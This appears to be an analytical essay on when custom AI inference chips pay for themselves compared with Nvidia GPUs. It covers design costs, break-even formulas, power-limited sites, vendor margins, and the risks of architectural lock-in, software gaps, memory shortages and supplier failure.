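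$$A_{\text{target}} = L\,(1+g)^T$$

With GPU efficiency improving by 40% a year, a chip that takes three and a half years to reach volume production has to be 3.2 times as efficient as today's GPU to match the GPUs available by then, and 4.9 times as efficient to beat them by a factor of 1.5. If the project takes two years, those targets fall to 2.0 and 2.9 times.

Even short delays reduce a chip's efficiency lead. If GPU efficiency improves by 40% a year, a three-month delay cuts a 1.5-fold lead to 1.38, and a major revision that adds six months cuts it to 1.27. If GPU efficiency doubles in a year, the same delays cut the lead to 1.26 and 1.06. A design expected to be 1.5 times as efficient as the GPUs available at launch therefore has little room for the revision that nearly every first chip needs, unless the schedule already allows for it.

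## Working out whether a custom chip pays for itself

Even if a custom chip is still more efficient than the best GPU when it launches, the company has to recover what it spent on the design. It pays this non-recurring engineering cost once, whether it builds a thousand chips or a million, so the case for building the chip depends on volume as well as efficiency.

### What a design costs

The usual estimate for developing a chip on a 2-nanometre process is $725 million. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) gives this as the cost from the start of the project to finished silicon. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* traces the number to the consultancy International Business Strategies, which put software at about $314 million and verification at about $154 million. The remaining $257 million or so covers everything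 else, including architecture, licensed circuits, layout and masks. For the 3-nanometre process, which Jalapeño uses, the component maker VBsemi gives $581 million without explaining where the figure comes from.

Some projects cost far less than the common estimates. Adrian (2025), in *What Does Advanced-Process Chip Design Cost?*, argues that these estimates are too high, partly because many modern chips repeatedly use the same block. An older Design & Reuse article compared projections of $300 million with actual costs of $20 million to $50 million for companies that could reuse many existing circuits.

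Data-centre AI chips are probably near the top of the range. The blog Live in the Future cites a Reuters estimate of at least $500 million, with more than 500 engineers working for three to five years. Pay alone could account for that, since 500 engineers at an assumed $400,000 each per year would cost $500 million in two and a half years.

Masks make up a smaller share of the cost. Xiaomi paid $20 million for the first 3-nanometre tape-out of its phone processor, according to Li in *How a US$20M TSMC tape-out led to Xiaomi's 3nm breakthrough*. SemiAnalysis puts one advanced mask set at tens of millions of dollars, and most chips need more than one. Three sets at $30 million each would cost $90 million, less than a fifth of a $500 million project.

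After launch, a company still has to pay programmers to support each new model and pay its design partner, such as Broadcom, a margin on every chip. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reports that Anthropic agreed to buy 400,000 Ironwood TPUs from Broadcom for about $10 billion, or $25,000 each in finished racks. Five percent of that order is $500 million, as much as designing a whole chip costs, so a buyer of this size may save more by negotiating the margin than by trimming the engineering budget.

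### The break-even volume

The number of chips a company has to use before it recovers the one-off cost is

$$N = \frac{F}{s \times 8{,}760 \times u \times T}$$

Here *F* is the one-off cost, *s* the saving per chip for each hour of use, *u* the share of the time the chip is in use and *T* its life in years. A year has 8,760 hours. If the one-off cost is $500 million and each chip saves $0.50 per hour of use, a chip in use 80% of the time for four years saves about $14,000, so the company needs about 36,000 chips to recover the one-off cost. At Jalapeño's 1.25 kilowatts each, those would fill a 45-megawatt site.

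The saving from a custom chip should be calculated by comparing its cost with that of the GPU time needed to do the same work. Ibarra and colleagues estimate the total cost of owning a GB300, including hardware, building and electricity, at $2.36 per GPU-hour. At its peak on DeepSeek R1, a Jalapeño chip produces about 83% as many tokens per second as a GB300, so each hour it runs replaces $1.96 of GPU time. To save $0.50 an hour, the chip would have to cost $1.46 an hour.

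Google's Ironwood suggests that such a saving is realistic. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that the chip costs Google $1.03 an hour. That is about $0.79 an hour less than it would cost to buy enough B200s to do the same work at 20 tokens per second per user, and about $0.45 less at 100.

The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Favourable case | Chips needed | Unfavourable case | Chips needed |
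|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off cost ($500 million) | $250 million | 18,000 | $725 million | 52,000 |
| Saving per hour ($0.50) | $1.00 | 18,000 | $0.10 | 178,000 |
| Life (4 years) | 6 years | 24,000 | 2 years | 71,000 |
| Share of time in use (80%) | 95% | 30,000 | 50% | 57,000 |

The saving per hour matters most because it is the difference between two larger numbers. If GPUs became only 10% cheaper, the $1.96 of GPU work would cost $1.76, the saving would fall to $0.30 and the company would need 59,000 chips to break even. Doubling the planned design cost would raise the number of chips needed only slightly more than this 10% price cut would.

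The formula also leaves out the cost of capital. If the company spends the money an average of two years before launch and wants a 10% annual return, the break-even volume rises from 36,000 to about 52,000.

For the largest buyers, the one-off cost hardly matters. OpenAI's agreement with Broadcom covers 10 gigawatts of chips, on both 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). At 1.25 kilowatts each, that is about 8 million chips. Even if one design on each process cost as much as the high estimates above, the two together would add about $160 per chip.

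### What lower power use is worth

At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a GB300 drawing 2.55 kilowatts of utility power costs about $0.20 an hour, or about 9% of the chip's cost of ownership. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives a lower power draw of 2.12 kilowatts and a lower cost of ownership of $2.31 an hour, which would make electricity's share 7%.

Most of the rest is hardware. A GB200 rack costs about $3.9 million with networking and storage, according to SemiAnalysis, or $54,000 per GPU. Over four years, that is $1.55 an hour before interest. A new chip that did a GB300's work with half the electricity, but otherwise cost the same, would save 10 cents an hour. The company would need 175,000 of these chips to recover $500 million, so lower electricity bills alone rarely justify a new design.

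Efficiency is worth far more to an operator who cannot get more power, because a more efficient chip would let them sell more tokens from the same supply. Shan and colleagues report that data-centre power limits OpenAI more than budget does, and that grid connections repeatedly take longer than hardware or construction.

A 100-megawatt site can power about 39,200 GB300s. Suppose the operator sells 80% of the chips' time at $5.00 an hour, SemiAnalysis's retail rate for a GB300, and customers pay the same per token whichever chip produces it. The custom chip in the table produces 1.5 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300, at the same cost per token. Vera Rubin produces twice as many as the GB300, and each token costs about a third less, close to what Ibarra and colleagues found against GB200 at ordinary speeds.

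| Chip at a 100 MW site | Revenue per year | Cost of ownership per year | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | $1.37 billion | $0.81 billion | $0.56 billion |
| Custom chip, 1.5 times the output | $2.06 billion | $1.22 billion | $0.85 billion |
| Vera Rubin, twice the output | $2.75 billion | $1.08 billion | $1.67 billion |

Compared with GB300, the custom chip earns an extra $280 million a year, enough to recover $500 million in under two years from one site. Keeping output constant and using a third less power would instead save only $23 million a year. But buying Vera Rubin earns twice as much as the custom chip and needs no design project. A company that compares its chip with last year's GPU can therefore lose money on a project it expected to be profitable.

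At a site like this, a chip that matched the current GPU, Vera Rubin, on cost per token but produced 10% more tokens per megawatt would add about $170 million a year.

These sums assume the operator can sell the extra tokens. Dborin calculates in *What is a Megawatt Worth?* that an operator running open-weight models on GB300s could earn 3 to 10 times the market rent, which he puts at about $6 an hour. He works for a company that sells inference, and he assumes steady demand all year for every token the racks can produce. He also thinks selling the tokens is harder than generating them. If the value of a GB300-hour fell from $5.00 to $2.95, the extra output of the custom chip in the table would only just cover its cost.

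### When to leave general-purpose processors

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) models when a user should switch to a specialised processor. The answer depends on how much faster that processor is, its one-off cost, its price per chip, the number of chips the user needs and how quickly general-purpose processors improve. The last factor matters because the specialised processor starts out faster but doesn't improve, so its lead shrinks as general-purpose processors get better each year.

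A custom chip pays off at a much lower volume when general-purpose processors improve slowly. When they improved by 48% a year, as they did in the early 2000s, a custom design 100 times as fast needed a volume of about 83,000 chips to pay off, and one twice as fast needed about a million. At 8% a year, the rate from 2008 to 2013, those volumes fell to about 15,000 and 81,000.

The same reasoning can be applied to the $500 million chip. If the cost of doing its work on the newest GPU starts at *c* and GPUs deliver a fraction *g* more work per dollar each year, the average cost of that work over *T* years is

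$$\bar{c} = c\,\frac{1-(1+g)^{-T}}{T\,\ln(1+g)}$$

The saving per hour is this average minus the hourly cost of the custom chip. With *c* at $1.96, four years of life and 80% use, the company needs this many chips:

| Yearly gain in GPU work per dollar | Custom chip at $1.46 an hour | At $0.98 (half the GPU's cost) | At $0.65 (a third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36,000 | 18,000 | 14,000 |
| 8% | 79,000 | 25,000 | 17,000 |
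| 20% | never pays | 43,000 | 24,000 |
| 49% | never pays | never pays | 55,000 |

The last row is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast AI chips have improved since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. That is close to the rate at which general-purpose processors improved in the early 2000s, when specialised chips rarely succeeded. On this test, a custom chip must, at launch, do the work at about a third of the GPU's cost. In the tests against the B200, Ironwood's best result was 57% of the GPU's cost, based on what the chip costs Google.

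The test is too strict for a company that owns its hardware, because it always compares the custom chip with the newest GPU. That might suit someone who rents GPUs by the month, but a company that buys them also uses ageing chips for four years, so the 0% row is the better guide for a single purchase. GPU progress still counts in full during the design project, and again for every batch of chips ordered after the first.

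Thompson and Spanuth also expected a feedback effect. As users leave general-purpose processors, the makers have less money to improve them, which gives more users a reason to leave. That fits the move from CPUs to GPUs, but it has not happened yet among AI chips. Broadcom has six confirmed customers for custom accelerators, yet Nvidia's chips have kept improving quickly because the market has grown fast enough to pay for both.

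### Cheaper, older processes

*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined the one-off cost of specialised chips by comparing manufacturing processes for four data-centre uses: Bitcoin mining, Litecoin mining, video transcoding and deep learning. A specialised chip is often more efficient than it needs to be to beat a general-purpose one, so its designer can trade some of that efficiency for a cheaper design. For many workloads, the newest process in the study, 16 nanometres, did not give the lowest total cost, and much older ones such as 65 nanometres made specialised chips worthwhile for more users.

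The same research group had earlier proposed, as a rule of thumb, that a custom chip is likely to save money if running the workload on existing hardware costs at least twice the chip's one-off cost each year, and the chip at least halves the cost of the work. For a $500 million design, the first condition means spending at least $1 billion a year, or running about 48,000 GB300s. Many large AI companies meet that condition, but the second is harder to meet. Even Jalapeño only matched Vera Rubin on tokens per dollar.

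At today's volumes, the advice to use old processes applies mainly to small makers. By VBsemi's figures, designing for 7 nanometres instead of 3 would save $332 million. Spread over 36,000 chips, that saves $0.33 per hour of use, enough to compensate for a noticeably slower chip. Spread over a million chips, it saves about one cent, which even a slight loss of efficiency would cancel. SRAM chips such as Groq's LPU are an exception, because they gain little from newer processes.

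### Nvidia's margin or better engineering

A custom chip can lower the cost per token because its design is better or because its owner no longer pays Nvidia's profit. Ironwood's results give a rough split between the two. At 20 tokens per second per user, the chip produced only 5% more tokens than a B200, but 76.7% more tokens per dollar at Google's own cost. The rest of the gain, a factor of 1.68, comes from Ironwood's lower hourly cost.

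Engineering explains part of that difference too. If Ironwood drew a full kilowatt less utility power than a B200, the electricity savings would account for 8 cents of the 70-cent gap, and needing a smaller building would account for some more. But Patel and colleagues put Ironwood's peak arithmetic speed and bandwidth only about 10% below GB200's, with the same memory capacity, so the two probably cost similar amounts to make. They also note that Nvidia earns its margin on the whole system, including CPUs, switches and cables, while Broadcom's margin is much lower.

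If Nvidia's gross margin is 75% and a design partner's is 60%, Nvidia charges 4 times what the hardware costs to make and the partner charges 2.5 times. Identical hardware would then be 38% cheaper from the partner. Google's hourly cost for Ironwood is 40% below that of a B200, a similar gap, so most of Google's saving per token in this test probably comes from avoiding Nvidia's margin.

The ranking of chips can depend on whose costs a study counts. Epoch AI gives Google's older TPU v6e 2.5 times the peak performance per dollar of the GB300, but it prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partner and the GB300 at what customers pay Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* covers both cases for Ironwood, whose lead over the B200 falls from 76.7% at Google's internal cost to 50.4% for a customer who pays Google's or Broadcom's price.

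Tokens per megawatt measure engineering better than tokens per dollar because they exclude suppliers' profit margins. Jalapeño is somewhat ahead of Vera Rubin on tokens per megawatt and level with it on tokens per dollar, even though OpenAI pays Broadcom a lower margin than Nvidia charges. At equal margins, Vera Rubin's tokens would have been cheaper in that comparison, although speculative decoding on Jalapeño could reverse the order.

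Nvidia can lower its price at any time, but it needs a new chip to catch up on efficiency. Patel and colleagues estimate that even before OpenAI had deployed any TPUs, it saved about 30% on its Nvidia fleet because it could credibly threaten to buy them. They think Nvidia would rather invest in its customers than cut prices openly. A 30% discount would lower the cost of the GPU work from $1.96 an hour to $1.37, less than the $1.46 an hour for the custom chip meant to replace it.

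A company may still profit from a chip it hardly uses if having the chip helps it negotiate a discount from its supplier. Cutting the cost of 100,000 GB300s by 30% would save about $620 million a year, more than the assumed design cost. OpenAI's finance chief writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that credible choice between suppliers helps the company "maintain pricing discipline". However, OpenAI got its discount without a chip of its own. A company that mainly wants to avoid Nvidia's margin can make its software run on TPUs and ask both suppliers for a price, which costs much less than $500 million and takes less time than designing a chip.

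## How a commitment to one architecture fails, and how to limit the loss

The break-even calculations assume that a custom chip stays useful for its whole planned life. But some chips have lost their value early because models changed, software or memory was missing, or the supplier was sold or gave up.

### When models change shape

Google's TPUs used matrix arrays of 128 by 128 units from the second generation to the fifth. Since TPU v6e, the arrays have been 256 by 256 units, so each array can do four times as many operations per clock cycle if the matrices are large enough to fill it. The compiler pads smaller matrices with zeros, and the units that multiply those zeros do no useful work.

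Each attention head in Llama 3 8B works with vectors of length 128 (the head dimension). These vectors fitted the old array exactly but fill only half the width of the new one, so attention can use at most 50% of the array, as Ibarra and colleagues explain. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, has a head dimension of 64, which limits attention to 25%. Nvidia's GPUs multiply matrices in much smaller blocks and waste almost no capacity at either head dimension.

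The loss in total output depends on how much of the work is attention. The table gives estimates of this loss for prefill on a model of Llama 3 8B's size, assuming that arithmetic is the only limit and that everything except attention fills the array. The last column is for the same total arithmetic with twice as many heads.

| Prompt length | Attention's share of the arithmetic | Output at head dimension 128 | Output at head dimension 64 |
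|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 12% | 90% | 74% |
| 32,000 tokens | 34% | 74% | 49% |
| 128,000 tokens | 68% | 60% | 33% |

Memory usually limits the speed of decode, so idle multipliers matter less there, but padding can also waste memory. In one setup on Ironwood, half of each block of KV cache was padding. Google's engineers rearranged the data, which doubled the usable cache and raised throughput by 16.5% with 128 simultaneous requests. Software can therefore make up for part of a mismatch, but the work takes engineers' time. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a model with suitable dimensions takes weeks of tuning, while one with awkward dimensions needs new kernels just to match a GPU.

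Developers publish these dimensions with every open-weight model, so a buyer can check them against the chip's array on the day of release. Two early warnings are a run of popular models that fit the array badly and a chipmaker that takes months to support each new model.

Developers also adopt new kinds of layer. Qwen3.5 replaces ordinary attention in many of its layers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent calculation that updates a fixed-size record as it reads each token. Google's engineers had to write new TPU code for Gated DeltaNet, but a chip with ordinary attention built into its circuits might not have been able to run the model at all.

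### What became of Etched's bet

The American start-up Etched set out to build Sohu, a chip that could run only transformers, the family of models to which nearly all large language models belong. In its 2024 announcement, *Etched is Making the Biggest Bet in AI*, the company wrote that "our chips will be useless" if another architecture replaced transformers. In return, it said, a server with eight Sohu chips would process more than 500,000 tokens a second on Llama 70B and replace 160 H100s.

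Etched's figure of 500,000 tokens a second must include the prompt tokens. Each request in its test had 2,048 tokens of input and 128 of output. At two operations per weight for each token, processing 500,000 tokens a second takes about 9 quadrillion operations a second per chip. If all 500,000 were output tokens, processing the prompts as well would raise the requirement to about 149 quadrillion, ten times GB300's 4-bit rate. With input and output counted together, the server would have written about 29,000 of the 500,000 tokens each second.

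Etched argued that transformers had hardly changed since GPT-2 and that serving them was limited by arithmetic. Transformers remain dominant, but both assumptions have weakened. Leading models now use mixture-of-experts layers, compressed attention and recurrent layers, and coding agents reread long cached contexts, which puts more load on memory. Etched wrote that its chip, Sohu, could not run recurrent networks, so the chip as described could not have run Qwen3.5, which has recurrent layers.

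Etched has since changed its design. The Next Web's *Etched raises $700M at a $21B valuation led by Jane Street* (2026) reported in June that Etched's first chip had worked at the first attempt and that its systems were running DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The article also reported that the current system has a low-voltage chip for prefill and a fast pool of memory that many chips share for decode. Sohu was meant to run any transformer, although the article describes the original idea as etching a single model into silicon.

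By June 2026 Etched had signed more than $1 billion of contracts. In August it shipped its first rack, to the trading firm Jane Street, and raised $700 million at a valuation of $21 billion, up from $5 billion in December. These are signs of demand, but Jane Street was already an investor. Etched's *From Zero to One* (2026) gives no speed, power draw or price, so outsiders cannot yet judge the hardware's efficiency. Etched was able to abandon its narrow design because it had not sold any chips. A customer with a hall full of Sohu servers would have had to keep them.

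### When the mix of work shifts

A fleet can also lose output while every model still runs well. Suppose an operator divides its chips between prefill and decode. If *s* is prefill's share of the fleet's capacity and *p* its share of the work, the output compared with a fully flexible fleet is

$$\text{output} = \min\left(\frac{s}{p},\; \frac{1-s}{1-p}\right)$$

If the chips are split equally between prefill and decode, and so is the work, no output is lost. If prefill grows to 70% of the work, output falls to 0.5/0.7, or 71%, and the decode chips are idle 57% of the time. To break even, each specialised chip would have to do 1.4 times as much work as a flexible chip of the same cost, or 1.6 times as much if prefill reached 80%. The same losses occur if decode grows instead.

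Quilici and colleagues report that long agent sessions have come to dominate commercial inference since November 2025, and that OpenAI's enterprise customers began spending more on agents than on ChatGPT in April 2026. It is hard to predict whether such a change will favour prefill or decode, because most of an agent's input is already in the KV cache. When 95% of a 142,000-token prompt is cached, the chips have to process the other 7,100 tokens. If the cached share drops to 90%, that number doubles to 14,200.

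Software alone can cause a larger swing. In a test of the model MiniMax M3 on GB200, one way of dividing the work resulted in only 28.8% of the input being read from the cache, when 96% was possible. The system therefore processed 71% of the input instead of 4%, nearly 18 times as much. An operator can spot such problems early by tracking the cache hit rate and the queues for each group of chips. The split between the groups is wrong if requests wait for one while the other is idle.

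### When the software falls behind

AMD's MI355X has 1.5 times the memory of Nvidia's B200, which should suit very large models. On the day Kimi K3 was released, the MI355X could run short, single-turn requests on it using vLLM, the open-source serving software. But Quilici and colleagues found the chip completely unusable for long sessions in the first week. On another model, GLM 5.3, Nvidia's chips were up to five times as cost-efficient at 150 tokens a second per user. AMD's chip would have been more expensive to use even if AMD had given it away, because the customer would still have paid for power, buildings and operation.

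AMD's chips beat GB300 on performance per dollar in parts of the same tests when they ran ATOM, AMD's own faster software. But most AI labs do not want to use ATOM in production because it lacks many features they need. A chip that does well only in short tests, or only with its maker's own serving software, may therefore disappoint in production.

Gaps in software support can hold back Nvidia's chips too. Kimi K3 is too large for one eight-GPU B200 server, and vLLM could not at first combine speculative decoding with the method it used to spread the model over several servers. For a time, AMD's MI355X was far ahead of the B200 on this model. Many more programmers work on such problems for Nvidia's chips, so they tend to get solved sooner.

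### When memory runs out

A good chip with good software still needs memory, and HBM will probably stay scarce until at least the end of 2027. At the break-even volume of 36,000 chips, with six HBM stacks on each, a project would need 216,000 stacks. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks alone use more than twice that many every month, so memory makers have little reason to put the smaller customer first. Huxiu's *GPU帝国松动* (2026) argues that this scarcity protects Nvidia because it makes specialised chips more expensive in the short term.

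The warning sign is a launch date without a signed memory contract. Some start-ups have tried to secure memory in other ways. Dina (2026), in *Etched raises $300M at a $10.3B valuation, SK Hynix in*, reports that the memory maker SK hynix invested in Etched in July. The stake gives SK hynix an interest in Etched's success but does not guarantee deliveries.

Positron, another American start-up, avoids HBM and builds inference servers with commodity memory, according to *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment* (Knight, 2026). Matching the bandwidth of one HBM4 stack takes about 32 ordinary DDR5 modules, so this design suits buyers who need capacity more than speed. It also offers only partial protection, because the price of ordinary memory jumped in 2026 too.

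### When a supplier depends on one customer, or is sold

In its 2024 filing for a stock-market listing, Cerebras disclosed that 87% of its revenue in the first half of that year came from G42, an Abu Dhabi company that was also an investor. A US security review of G42's stake then delayed the listing. This dependence also put Cerebras's other customers at risk, because if G42 had stopped buying, Cerebras might have been unable to pay for its next chip or for software updates.

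Cerebras has since found another very large customer in OpenAI, which has agreed to take 750 megawatts of its systems in stages, according to Huxiu. But Cerebras now depends on a customer that is developing a partial substitute, Jalapeño, which can serve a single user at around 700 tokens a second on very large models. Before signing, a buyer can look up a listed supplier's largest customers, which it has to disclose, or ask a private supplier for the same information.

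A rival can gain control of a supplier's chip design, as Nvidia did with Groq's. Companies could once buy Groq's chips, called LPUs, to become less dependent on Nvidia. In December 2025 Nvidia paid about $20 billion for Groq's technology and team, formally as a licence rather than a takeover. The deal gave the design far more money and manufacturing capacity, but Nvidia now develops the LPU as an addition to its own GPUs, so Groq's customers no longer have an independent source for the next generation. A buyer can ask for guaranteed spare parts, access to the software's source code and a right to cancel if the supplier changes hands, but none of these would produce a successor chip.

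### When the owner gives up

Several well-funded projects ended before their chips reached large-scale use, or soon after:

| Project | What happened | Earlier sign |
|---|---|---|
| Nervana | Intel bought the company in 2016 and dropped its chips in early 2020 | Intel had just paid $2 billion for Habana, which made competing chips |
| Meta's first inference chip | Meta scrapped it and in 2022 ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs | Poor results in a small deployment |
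| Graphcore | SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for less than the roughly $700 million it had raised | Revenue of $2.7 million in 2022 |
| Tesla's Dojo | Tesla broke up the team in August 2025 | Tesla was buying large numbers of Nvidia GPUs for the same work |

The cases differ. Dojo was for training, and Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla would resume work on a third version. Graphcore kept its models in SRAM years before Nvidia took an interest in Groq, which does the same, so a company's failure does not prove its idea was bad. In three of the four cases, the owner had another chip that could do the same job. Customers should worry when their supplier pays for a second design or buys a competitor's chips.

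Meta lost the least relative to its size, because it tested the chip in a small deployment before building its services around it. The delay probably hurt Meta more than the chip itself, since it then had to buy a great many GPUs at once when it could have been ordering them for years.

### Buying only GPUs is also a commitment

A company that avoids all these risks by buying Nvidia's GPUs depends on a single supplier instead. Patel and Singh cite a projection that Nvidia will hold 70% to 75% of the accelerator market through the decade. At about $54,000 of hardware per GPU, a 20% price rise would add $1.1 billion to the cost of 100,000 GPUs, and a customer whose software runs only on Nvidia's chips could do little to avoid paying it.

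The GPUs also lose value, though how fast is disputed. A cost of $54,000 comes to $1.03 an hour over six years, $1.54 over four and $3.08 over two. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that AI chips are useful for only two to three years, and that large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers write GPUs off over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that A100s from 2020 were still busy.

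At the start of 2025, Amazon and Meta changed the assumed life of some servers in their accounts, in opposite directions. Amazon cut it from six years to five, citing the pace of progress in AI, while Meta extended it to five and a half years.

Benchmarks favour replacing older chips for some work and keeping them for other work. Quilici and colleagues found that the B300, using 4-bit numbers, had 12 times the H100's performance per dollar on Qwen3.5. An owner who has already paid for an H100 needs to consider only its running costs. If those are a third of the total cost of ownership, each token from the H100 still costs four times as much as one from a new B300, even with the B300's purchase price included. For that work, the H100 is worth replacing after three years.

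On DeepSeek V4 Pro, by contrast, the H200 was competitive with the B200 on performance per dollar when serving a few users at a time, but fell behind with many users because it has too little memory. An operator can therefore move ageing GPUs to lightly loaded services, smaller models or non-urgent work.

How long a GPU keeps its value also depends on whether its owner is short of chips or power. When new chips are scarce, even an inefficient old one earns money. When power is scarce, the old chip uses electricity that a new one could use to produce several times as many tokens. A six-year life is therefore plausible if chips are scarce but optimistic if power is. A specialised chip has the same problem and fewer alternative uses, so its owner should assume a shorter life than for a GPU of the same age.

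### How hardware shapes the models

Chips and models do not develop independently. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are one of the main examples. Researchers had worked out the key methods by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow to show what those methods could do. GPUs, designed for video games, happened to be good at the necessary arithmetic. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

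Hooker warns that specialised chips make it more expensive to try unusual ideas. Capsule networks, a proposed way to recognise objects from different angles, use operations that run poorly on GPUs and TPUs, so researchers found them hard to test at scale. Such examples show that hardware affects which ideas get tested, but not that the neglected ideas would have won. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) similarly argues that transformers suit GPUs unusually well, but that this does not make them inferior to their rivals. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that hardware's influence can speed up progress by concentrating effort on methods that already run well.

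Etched used the hardware lottery to argue that a transformer chip would be safe, because developers would keep choosing transformers if they ran fastest on every machine. The argument was broadly right about transformers as a family but a poor guide to the details of their design, because most developers design for the GPUs they have. For example, a head dimension of 64 reduces the work attention requires and carries almost no penalty on a GPU, so developers had no reason to avoid it, even though it leaves three-quarters of a TPU's array idle.

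The lottery therefore favours the most common hardware over specialised chips with a small market share. A company that trains its own models is better protected, because it can choose dimensions and layer types that suit its chip. Google can do this with Gemini, and OpenAI designed Jalapeño with its own future models in mind. A cloud company that serves other developers' models can't make these choices, so it needs a more flexible chip.

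### Spreading the risk

OpenAI uses or plans to use chips from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras as well as its own chip, Jalapeño. Jalapeño is not designed for training, so OpenAI will still need other chips for that, as Axios points out. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, and confirmed in August that it is exploring a chip of its own. If one supplier raises its prices or cancels a product, these companies can move some of their work to other chips.

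Using several suppliers has two drawbacks. Each kind of chip needs its own kernels, tests and specialists, which only a large company can easily afford. The suppliers also share some bottlenecks. Most advanced AI chips are made by TSMC and use HBM from the same few makers, so a company that buys from Nvidia, AMD and Google is still exposed to a memory shortage. SRAM chips made by another manufacturer, such as Groq's chips, reduce that risk, but they cannot replace GPUs for most work.

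Renting shifts the risk of obsolescence to the chip's owner. According to Ibarra and colleagues, Anthropic is buying about 400,000 of the million or more TPUs it has committed to and renting the rest through Google's cloud. A GB300 rents at retail for about $5.00 an hour and costs about $2.36 an hour to own. If a buyer must pay the ownership cost for four years and the chip has no resale value, renting is cheaper for anyone who needs it for less than about 23 months. A long rental contract lowers the price but brings back much of the commitment that renting avoids.

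A company can also order in stages. Suppose it plans to spend $1 billion on a new kind of chip that has a 30% chance of failing within a year and losing 80% of its value. If the company buys everything at once, the expected loss is $240 million. If it first buys a quarter and orders the rest only after a successful year, the expected loss is $60 million.

Delay also costs money. If the chips would save 10% of their price each year, waiting a year to buy the other three-quarters forgoes $75 million when the chip succeeds. With these numbers, staging the purchase is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 11%, which a first-generation chip from a new supplier could easily exceed. But in a shortage, a buyer who orders late may not get the chips at all, so it should try to secure an option on the later batches.

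### Flexible chips and mixed fleets

A designer can reduce the risk within the chip. OpenAI rejected disaggregated serving for Jalapeño, so every chip can handle both phases of inference. Shan and colleagues explain that the same reasoning applies to speculative decoding, because if the small guessing model ran on separate chips, sending its guesses across the network could use up the time that guessing saves. Jalapeño can also work with smaller matrices than the large arrays in TPUs, Trainium and Etched's chips can, so awkward model dimensions should waste less of its computing capacity.

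An operator can get a similar benefit by specialising only part of the fleet. The table assumes that specialised chips do 1.4 times as much work as flexible ones of the same cost and are divided equally between prefill and decode. In the mixed fleet, 40% of the budget goes to flexible chips, which the operator assigns to whichever phase needs them.

| Prefill's share of the work | All flexible | All specialised | 60% specialised, 40% flexible |
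|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 140 | 124 |
| 70% | 100 | 100 | 117 |
| 90% | 100 | 78 | 91 |

The mixed fleet produces somewhat less than the specialised one when the forecast is right, but loses much less output when it is wrong. If the operator thinks the cases in the first two rows are equally likely, the mixed fleet has almost the same average output as the specialised one and a far better worst case. A company that already owns many GPUs can build such a fleet by gradually adding specialised chips and keeping its GPUs as the flexible part.

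### What AI-written software changes

Weak software has harmed many new chips, but AI can now write much of the software a chip needs. In the best test of this so far, OpenAI's engineers spent two months using Codex to tune the three benchmark models for Jalapeño. According to OpenAI, none of the three was in the original production plan. Some of the kernels run to about 3,000 lines, and Codex produced efficient code for DeepSeek's compressed attention without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers.

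This is good evidence that a new chip no longer needs years of accumulated software to run a model it was not designed for. The models differ in size and attention mechanism, so the result does not depend on one model happening to suit the chip. It also weakens one of Nvidia's main advantages. If the chip's maker has comparable AI tools, a buyer's likely wait to run a new model falls from many months to perhaps two.

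The test was easier than commercial use in several ways. The models were already public and other engineers had written fast code for them, which gave Codex examples to learn from and correct answers to check against. OpenAI had designed the chip to be easy for AI to program, and the chip's designers were available. The published results cover single-turn requests, not the long sessions on which AMD's software failed. TechInsights still considers Jalapeño's immature software a weak point.

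OpenAI itself notes that every new family of models will need new kernels. Two months is also a long time for a cloud company whose customers expect a new model on the day of its release, and vLLM often supports new models on Nvidia's GPUs that day. Code cannot add memory, increase a link's bandwidth or create circuits that the chip lacks. Codex might have found a better way to fit a head dimension of 64 into a large array, but it could not have made Sohu, as Etched described it, run a recurrent model.

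Competitors can also use AI to write kernels, which should improve performance on AMD's chips, TPUs and older GPUs, and may help H100s stay useful for longer. AI-written kernels also reduce the work of moving models from a specialised chip to other hardware. Before placing a large order, a buyer can test a maker's claims by choosing a model released in the past month and asking the maker to show it running in long sessions, with correct answers, within a fixed number of weeks.
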